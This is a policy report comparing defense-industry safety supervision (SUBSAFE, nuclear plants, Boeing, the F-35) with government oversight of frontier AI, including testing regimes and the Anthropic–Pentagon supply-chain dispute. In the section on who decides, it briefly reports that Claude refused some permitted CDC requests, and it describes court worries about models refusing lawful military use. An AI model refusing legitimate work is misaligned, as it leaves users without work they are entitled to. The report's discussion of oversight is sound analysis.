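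The Navy audits each submarine before certifying it and regularly audits shipyards, contractors and its own offices. It also gives people in the program annual training about the Thresher, partly to prevent complacency as the accident becomes more distant.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the results of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, to Congress in 2003. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The Scorpion had not yet been certified under SUBSAFE, and no certified submarine has sunk. In 2005, USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

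The comparison with 1915 overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were much more dangerous. The Navy lost only three submarines between the end of the Second World War and 1963, or about one every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost about ten more since then. SUBSAFE is probably not the only reason it avoided those losses, since navigation and equipment improved and the Navy's nuclear reactor program had its own strict standards. But the Soviet and Russian navies, which had access to broadly similar technology, lost four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000.

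The industry shrank over the same period that submarines became safer. At least six American shipyards were building nuclear submarines in the early 1960s, and a government yard had built the Thresher. Since the mid-1970s, only Newport News and General Dynamics' Electric Boat have built them. The two yards have shared the work on each Virginia-class submarine since 1998, so they barely compete.

SUBSAFE has also had a serious failure. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarines, falsified strength tests for at least 240 batches, about half of those the foundry made for Navy submarines. The Navy's audits missed the fraud until another employee noticed altered records. No submarine sank as a result, but the case shows that a system based on written evidence depends on people recording it honestly. A second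 foundry would have limited how many submarines received the suspect steel, but would not necessarily have exposed the fraud.

### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear power offers better statistical evidence, because it has many similar plants and records of small failures. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all American commercial reactors and could generally charge customers enough to cover their costs and earn a return, somewhat like a defense contractor on a cost-plus contract. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Ownership became more concentrated at the same time. Davis and Wolfram reported in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2011) that three companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

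Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, asked whether the new owners of nuclear plants cut corners on safety. The study compared the change in safety at plants that utilities sold with the change at plants they kept, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.2 a year, because the other 0.2 also occurred at plants that weren't sold. The method can mislead if the sold plants would have improved faster anyway, though Hausman adjusted for differences such as plant size and technology.

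Safety did not get worse, and it may have improved. Hausman (2014), writing about the study for the London School of Economics, reports that the sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The effect on output was much clearer. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, worth about $2.5 billion a year, mainly because the plants had fewer and shorter outages. Plants that run for more hours have more opportunities for incidents, so even a constant number of incidents would have meant a lower rate per hour of operation.

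The claim that safety improved is much less well supported than the claim that it did not collapse. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found much smaller and less significant effects, which were no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*, so the dispute may not be over. None of these studies can directly measure the chance of a meltdown, the risk people care about most.

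Hausman argues that outages cost the new owners more than they had cost regulated utilities. A running reactor produces electricity cheaply and can earn large profits at market prices, so the new owners lose a lot of money if a safety problem shuts it down. But this incentive only works if a regulator can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation. It also might not hold at a plant about to close for good, because the owner has few future profits to protect.

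The study doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer owners, because the same sales also brought new managers and competition from other power plants. A company that owns many reactors may also run them better. Defense consolidation mostly reduced competition, so applying these results directly to weapons would be a mistake. They are better evidence about what happens when a company loses a lot of money every day that its product is unsafe to use.

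### The power to stop work

The American submarine and Osprey programs had similarly few suppliers, and the same navy was in charge of much of the work, but their results were very different. This is the main reason to think that the number of firms matters less than the authority over them. In the submarine program, someone with no responsibility for the schedule can keep a boat out of deep water until the evidence is complete. Nobody had clear responsibility for making the Osprey program resolve its known risks.

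But legal power alone does not seem to be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work and didn't fully understand MCAS. NAVAIR grounded every Osprey for three months after the crash off Japan, then let them fly again, with restrictions, years before it could replace the gears. Hausman's argument depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission being strict, but in 2001 the commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay partly to limit the owner's losses.

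The more important difference may be who bears the burden of proof. A submarine stays out of deep water until its builder proves that it is safe, while an Osprey generally keeps flying until somebody proves that it is too dangerous. The second rule favors delaying repairs when the evidence is uncertain or the work is expensive. NASA had a similar problem before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Engineers who wanted better pictures of possible damage had to show that they needed them. The accident board cited SUBSAFE as a model and recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them.

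This conclusion calls for caution because all of these cases are famous for going very well or very badly. The Columbia board studied SUBSAFE because of its excellent record, and an independent authority that achieved nothing would have attracted much less attention. A fairer test would take every major weapon with one or two suppliers, record who could stop work on it, and compare accident rates. The cases also can't show that the number of firms has no effect, because that number hardly varies among them.

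Having fewer suppliers may well affect safety indirectly, because stopping work is easier when the customer has something else to use. The Navy can keep one submarine in port and send another, but grounding every Osprey leaves the Marines without their main transport aircraft. A government with a second supplier can therefore tolerate a stricter inspector, even if the second supplier's products are no safer.

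SUBSAFE also has an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Its rules cover a narrow set of dangers that engineers understand well, and an inspector can measure whether a weld is strong enough. AI developers can test a model for dangerous behavior, but no comparable measurement shows that it will behave safely in situations they didn't test. An AI authority could still demand proof before a release, but it would have to decide how much weaker that proof could be than the proof SUBSAFE requires.

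## Can a state supervise firms it cannot replace?

A state can supervise a firm it can't replace, but it loses much of its power to punish the firm by refusing to buy. It then depends more on knowing what the firm is doing, which takes experts, technical data and rights of access. The Pentagon has given up some of each. The American government can still choose among several AI companies, but the officials who test the companies' models have a small budget and no legal right of access to those models.

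### The Pentagon's tools

The Defense Contract Management Agency posts inspectors at major contractors' plants, where they check parts against the contract and decide whether to accept finished equipment. Another agency audits the companies' costs. Before a weapon goes into full production, the Pentagon's operational test office assesses whether it works in realistic conditions with ordinary troops. Officials can withhold payment from a company that fails to deliver. If a company breaks the law, they can suspend it from new contracts during an investigation or debar it, usually for up to three years.

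All of these tools are weaker against a sole supplier. An inspector who rejects a part may stop the only production line. Auditors have no competing bids to compare with a price, so they need the company's own records. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, the only maker of most of them, and found excess profit on 46. TransDigm had refused almost every request for cost data, which the law did not require it to provide for smaller purchases. It later repaid $16.1 million voluntarily.

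Operational testing can come too late to affect what the government buys. The Pentagon cannot go beyond limited production until the test office has reported, but limited production can be large. Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 F-35 fighters by March 2024, when the Pentagon approved full production. A bad test result at that point could have led to repairs, but the Pentagon would have been very unlikely to choose a different aircraft.

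The F-35 also shows how far a government can go in withholding payment. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s because the software for a major upgrade wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and parked them. The Pentagon then began accepting jets fit only for training, but withheld about $5 million per jet, roughly 6 percent of the price of the cheapest version. GAO reported in September 2025 that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. The contracts had allowed Lockheed Martin to deliver up to 60 days late and still earn part of the bonus for on-time delivery.

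### Boeing's suspension

The best test of suspension came in 2003, because the Air Force had a second supplier for some launches but not for others. On July 24 it suspended three Boeing rocket units after investigators found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two companies competed for military satellite launches in 1998. The Air Force moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed Martin and disqualified Boeing from three more, as Jablonski reported in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Universe Today (2003) put the lost business at $1 billion.

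The Air Force made its first exception within weeks, when it extended a Boeing contract in August for the Delta II rocket, which launched GPS satellites. On September 30 it hired Boeing to launch a spy satellite from California, where Lockheed Martin had no launch pad, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). The official announcement, U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003), called this a "compelling need exception" because only Boeing could fly the mission. The Air Force confirmed the same day that it planned to give the other three launches in that round to Lockheed Martin.

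This is unusually clear evidence that dependence weakens punishment. For the same offense by the same company, the Air Force enforced the suspension where Lockheed Martin could do the work instead and waived it where Lockheed Martin couldn't.

However, the Air Force also agreed to help Lockheed Martin build a $220 million launch pad on the West Coast, which would end Boeing's advantage there. Officials had expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted 20, the longest for a major defense contractor up to that time. To get the suspension lifted in March 2005, Boeing had to repay the $1.9 million cost of the Air Force's review and accept an outside compliance officer, a retired general who reported to the Air Force.

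Punishing one of two suppliers also made the government more dependent on the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003) records that the Air Force bought a launch from Lockheed Martin without competition in December 2003 because Boeing was ineligible. The government also paid to keep both suppliers in business. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted* reports that Lockheed Martin received $130 million to $140 million for its rocket infrastructure in fiscal years 2004 and 2005, and that the Air Force planned to help Boeing with similar costs.

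In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million to settle this case and another procurement scandal. At the end of that year, it combined its rocket business with that of Lockheed Martin, the victim, in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance. The venture had almost no competition for large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015. Boeing's offense involved stolen documents rather than unsafe rockets, so the Air Force might have been stricter about a danger to its own satellites.

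### The leverage of a sole buyer

Some of this history supports the opposite view, that a government has unusual power over a company that needs its orders. Boeing had few other customers for its large rockets, so it had good reason to accept the Air Force's conditions. Carril and Duggan suspected that similar buying power kept costs down after the mergers.

The Navy's submarine safety program may be the best example of a state supervising firms it can't easily replace. The Navy depends on two submarine builders, but neither has another buyer for nuclear submarines. The Navy can also refuse to certify an individual submarine, so it doesn't need to threaten a yard with the loss of all its work.

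A sole buyer therefore seems to have the most influence when it sets conditions before signing a contract and can enforce them without cancelling the contract. But this only works if the buyer knows what to demand and can check whether the supplier has delivered it.

### Access to the F-35's technical data

In 2001 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin broad responsibility for supporting the F-35, and it failed to secure all the technical data needed to maintain the aircraft, such as drawings, repair instructions and software details. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that this approach had created a perpetual monopoly.

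GAO reported that year that only about 55 percent of the F-35 fleet could perform at least one of its missions in March, against a target of 85 to 90 percent. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The military's own repair depots were years behind schedule, and mechanics relied on contractors for some of the work because they lacked the technical data to do it themselves. GAO had recommended a long-term plan for the F-35's intellectual property in 2014.

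The estimated cost of supporting the American fleet over its lifetime rose from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to $1.58 trillion in 2023, according to a later GAO report. Missing data explains only part of the increase, because the military also plans to fly the aircraft longer.

These figures measure readiness and money rather than accidents, but the same problem can affect safety. Mechanics without the repair data can't judge for themselves whether a repair is sound, and the government can't easily hire another company to check. An official with the authority to ground an aircraft may therefore not know when to use it.

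The data needed to maintain the F-35 would probably have been much cheaper in 2001, when Boeing was still offering a rival design. Congress has ordered the military services to take over managing F-35 maintenance by October 2027, but they have to negotiate for the data with a company they can't replace. This suggests that a government should settle its right to test and inspect an AI model before building the model into classified systems.

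### Fewer people to do the checking

Even complete data is of little use without people who can understand it. Mullins thinks that accounts of the 1990s focus too much on mergers and too little on the government's loss of its own staff. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which buys weapons and manages contracts, shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. Supervision may have declined by less than that, since spending on new equipment was also falling steeply. The later figures are more worrying because the workforce grew by only 21 percent from 2001 to 2015 while the value of new contract commitments grew by 43 percent, leaving each employee responsible for about 18 percent more money.

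Governments can also make a supplier irreplaceable by dismissing the employees who used to do the same work. In 1982, Fort Eustis, an army base in Virginia, hired a Northrop subsidiary to provide food, transportation, laundry and maintenance. Northrop had bid $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees, but its services ended up costing $600,000 more. By then the base no longer had the staff to compete for the next contract, so it had become dependent on a contractor for reasons unrelated to any merger.

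Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the military services would judge their new weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 employees to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said the office duplicated other work and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

Operational testing continues despite the cut because the services still run their own tests. But a service that has waited years for a weapon has a reason to view the results favorably, and the office has fewer people to challenge the service's judgment. The effect on accidents may not be visible for years, and even then it will be hard to separate from the effects of other causes.

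### The government contractor defense

Lawsuits can supplement official supervision, because a company that may have to compensate victims has a reason to look for faults. The Supreme Court greatly weakened this incentive for makers of military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, then part of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

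1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that designing a weapon involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which officials should make without a jury second-guessing them. It added that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The dissenters objected that the Court was giving contractors a protection that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact.

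The government contractor defense moves responsibility for an approved design from the maker to the state. But members of the military generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so their families may have nobody to hold liable. This makes competent government review more important, because if officials approve a design they don't understand, the company may escape liability even though nobody has properly examined the design.

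The third condition gives companies a good reason to disclose dangers, since a company that hides one can lose the defense. It helps less with dangers a company never looked for, because it covers only those the company knew about.

The defense may not protect an AI company that sells the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model. The Court gave the example of a government that orders stock helicopters by model number. Officials haven't really chosen the hatch's design, so the manufacturer should remain liable for it. An AI developer would have a better argument if it built a special model to detailed military requirements. Even then, it is unclear what "reasonably precise specifications" would mean for a system whose behavior comes from training. No American court appears to have decided the question.

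### Who tests AI models?

Most of the Pentagon's tools have a rough equivalent in AI, but the government can compel firms to comply with very few of these equivalents. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Defense tool | Nearest equivalent for AI | Can Washington compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Outside auditors hired by the companies | No |
| Operational testing | Government tests before release | No |
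| Technical data | Test versions with weaker safeguards | No |
| Withheld payment | Refusal to buy | Yes, but government sales are a small share of revenue |
| Suspension | Export-control orders | Yes, though the legal basis is disputed |

Cost audits matter less, because AI companies sell similar products to private customers and the government can see what those customers pay.

A small center at NIST, the federal standards institute within the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In some ways, its testers have better access than the mechanics who maintain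 the F-35. Developers often give them models with reduced or no safeguards, so they can measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. They can also test in classified facilities.

But the companies can withdraw this access, because it depends on voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. It also warns that the voluntary process President Trump ordered in June could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

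Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough for special review. The voluntary 30-day review takes place before developers share those models with other trusted partners. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it addresses one kind of misuse and largely leaves out accidents and misalignment. A model that a company uses only internally would not have to enter the process.

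Outsiders can't easily judge how well the tests work. The White House finalized the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Navy's submarine program already separates these two roles. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but the Pentagon funds many of them and also buys the models.

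The Commerce Department's center has more basic problems. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The cuts to the Pentagon's test office are expected to save 30 times the center's budget each year. The center has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and it has stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

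*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that AI companies are setting their own limits for acceptable risk, and that military AI should meet the same assurance standards as other critical defense systems. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody can yet estimate a comparable number for a language model in situations that testers haven't tried. By the paper's reasoning, this is a reason to keep such a model out of weapons rather than to invent an easier standard.

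### Auditors and emergency orders

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, independent outside auditors and board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding." *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since set a deadline of December 31 for hiring the auditors.

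The name "independent" makes these auditors sound more like resident inspectors than they will be. Boeing's compliance officer reported to the Air Force, which could reinstate the suspension. Under the accord, the AI auditors report their findings to the companies' own boards, and the government hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. The audits could still uncover serious problems, but they have some of the weakness of letting Boeing's employees certify its aircraft.

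The restriction on Fable 5 showed that Washington can act forcefully without a testing law. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Few defense officials could halt the use of a weapon their own forces needed. Restricting Fable 5 was presumably easier because other companies sold capable models.

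The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Two weeks after the first letter, the department let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again.

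The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the flaw in Fable's safeguards was. Officials feared serious cyberattacks, while Anthropic said the method revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. An independent tester with a published standard could have helped settle the disagreement, though it might not have prevented it.

Using this power harshly could reduce the government's access to information. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that developers might stop cooperating if they thought inaccurate tests would lead to such severe orders. But later in June, another developer agreed to release its new models first to a small group whose members it had disclosed to the government. Companies may therefore continue voluntary testing because they fear the alternative, even though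 no law requires it.

### New federal bills, state laws and Europe

Congress is considering bills that would give supervision a firmer legal basis. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a license before releasing a model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Navy does with submarine builders. None had become law by early December.

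Some U.S. states have legal powers that Washington lacks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a license or routinely tests models before release, and $1 million is a small penalty for a company with billions in revenue. However, state officials don't buy these companies' models for war, so they have less reason to overlook a problem.

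Congress could also take these powers away. A draft House bill in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

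Europe has no equal replacement for the best American models, so banning all of them would leave Europeans with worse models. But it can restrict one developer while others remain available, much as the Air Force could suspend Boeing from launches that Lockheed Martin could fly. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the governments that buy those systems remain largely responsible for supervising them.

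## Who decides how AI may be used when the military is the customer?

A missile's manufacturer explains what the missile can do, but the army that buys it normally chooses the targets. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep some control over how the Pentagon used its AI model Claude, and the government responded by shutting the company out of military contracts. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the government could do that.

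### Why arms makers stay out of it

Arms makers have good reasons for letting the buyer decide how weapons are used. The laws of war bind states and soldiers, elected officials answer for military operations, and a company knows much less about a target than the commander does. When restrictions on use exist, they usually come from a government. For example, the US government, rather than the manufacturer, limits what foreign buyers may do with American weapons.

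A company that objects to military work can turn it down. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Maven program after employees protested, and some robot makers have pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. Selling a product to the military and then limiting its use is much rarer. One precedent is SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, which, like Claude, began as a commercial product. SpaceX said in 2023 that it had restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

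AI companies have usage policies, which list things customers agree not to do, because they sell general-purpose products. A language model will attempt almost any task a user types in, including tasks its developer never tested. Anthropic's policy covers applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready," according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes the dispute in detail.

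Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values, and the commercial version has software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has monitoring software that cannot block anything and whose results Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore contractual promises that it could not enforce technically or check directly.

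### What the Pentagon demanded

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and for a long time Anthropic's restrictions on its use caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the military's version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human involved.

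In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

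The clause allows more than it may seem to. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that directive. Agencies can also legally buy some personal data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into profiles of millions of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that existing law was not written with this kind of surveillance in mind. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

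The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

Officials also worried about how the restrictions would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify that operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president,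 Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by February 27, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

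Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. As written, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude for its civilian payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorized a ban this broad.

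The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws about supply chain security. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon also bypassed the usual procedure for debarring a contractor. Its main justification for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a hostile party that might disable Claude during combat. But on March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

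Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the government actions challenged in her California court. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. Its judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, while other agencies could still use its products.

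### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported the next day that Lin had found unlawful retaliation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion.

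| Issue | California ruling | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive military computer systems | A broader 2018 procurement law |
| Does a supply chain risk require bad intent? | Yes, the law is about covert sabotage by an adversary | No, a well-meaning supplier can also be a risk |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
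| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, and no emergency excused this | Yes, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The designation stands |

The difference over intent comes mostly from the laws' wording. The 2010 law refers to sabotage by an "adversary," while the 2018 law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

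The judges' views of the technical evidence are harder to reconcile. Anthropic can't change or shut down a model already running on a military network, and the government eventually stopped arguing otherwise. Lin thought this undermined the main reason for the designation, especially because the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the military can't keep using old models forever and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of every new one. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas said at the May hearing that AI would be totally different in three months.

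The majority is right that tests can't prove a model will never refuse an order, just as they can't prove that it is safe. But as Lin noted, this is true of every company's models. It is a better argument for testing all of them thoroughly than for excluding one supplier.

The courts also disagreed about motive, and both had some evidence. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's hostility in the press had increased the risk. Both statements support Lin. But Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the contract term mattered a lot. By then, though, newspapers had covered the dispute, and Amodei had published a long essay about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both motives probably played a part. A disagreement about contract terms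 doesn't easily explain a ban on all business with military contractors.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that any company that replaced it would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

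On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

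### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If every AI company attached its own moral rules to its product, officers would also have to remember which rules applied to which system. In an emergency, they might have to wait for a company's permission to do something the law already allows.

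The military also needs suppliers it can depend on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had already refused some government requests, including prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

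In making Anthropic's case, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. He claimed only the right to refuse uses he thought unsafe or wrong. A company's engineers may also know things about a model's failures that a general doesn't, just as a missile maker knows the conditions in which its guidance system fails.

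Punishing a company for such a refusal could make AI less safe. Under the government contractor defense, a weapons maker has a legal reason to warn the government about known dangers. But AI developers have a reason to say less if saying that a model isn't ready for a task can lead to a security designation. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies also warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

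The Pentagon had a strong case for refusing Anthropic's terms and buying elsewhere, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker case for the designation. Government lawyers argued that Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought a complete break with Anthropic was simpler than reviewing every contractor's use of Claude. But in its written justification for the designation under the 2010 law, the Pentagon never explained why milder measures would not work, and ordinary procurement rules already include ways to exclude subcontractors.

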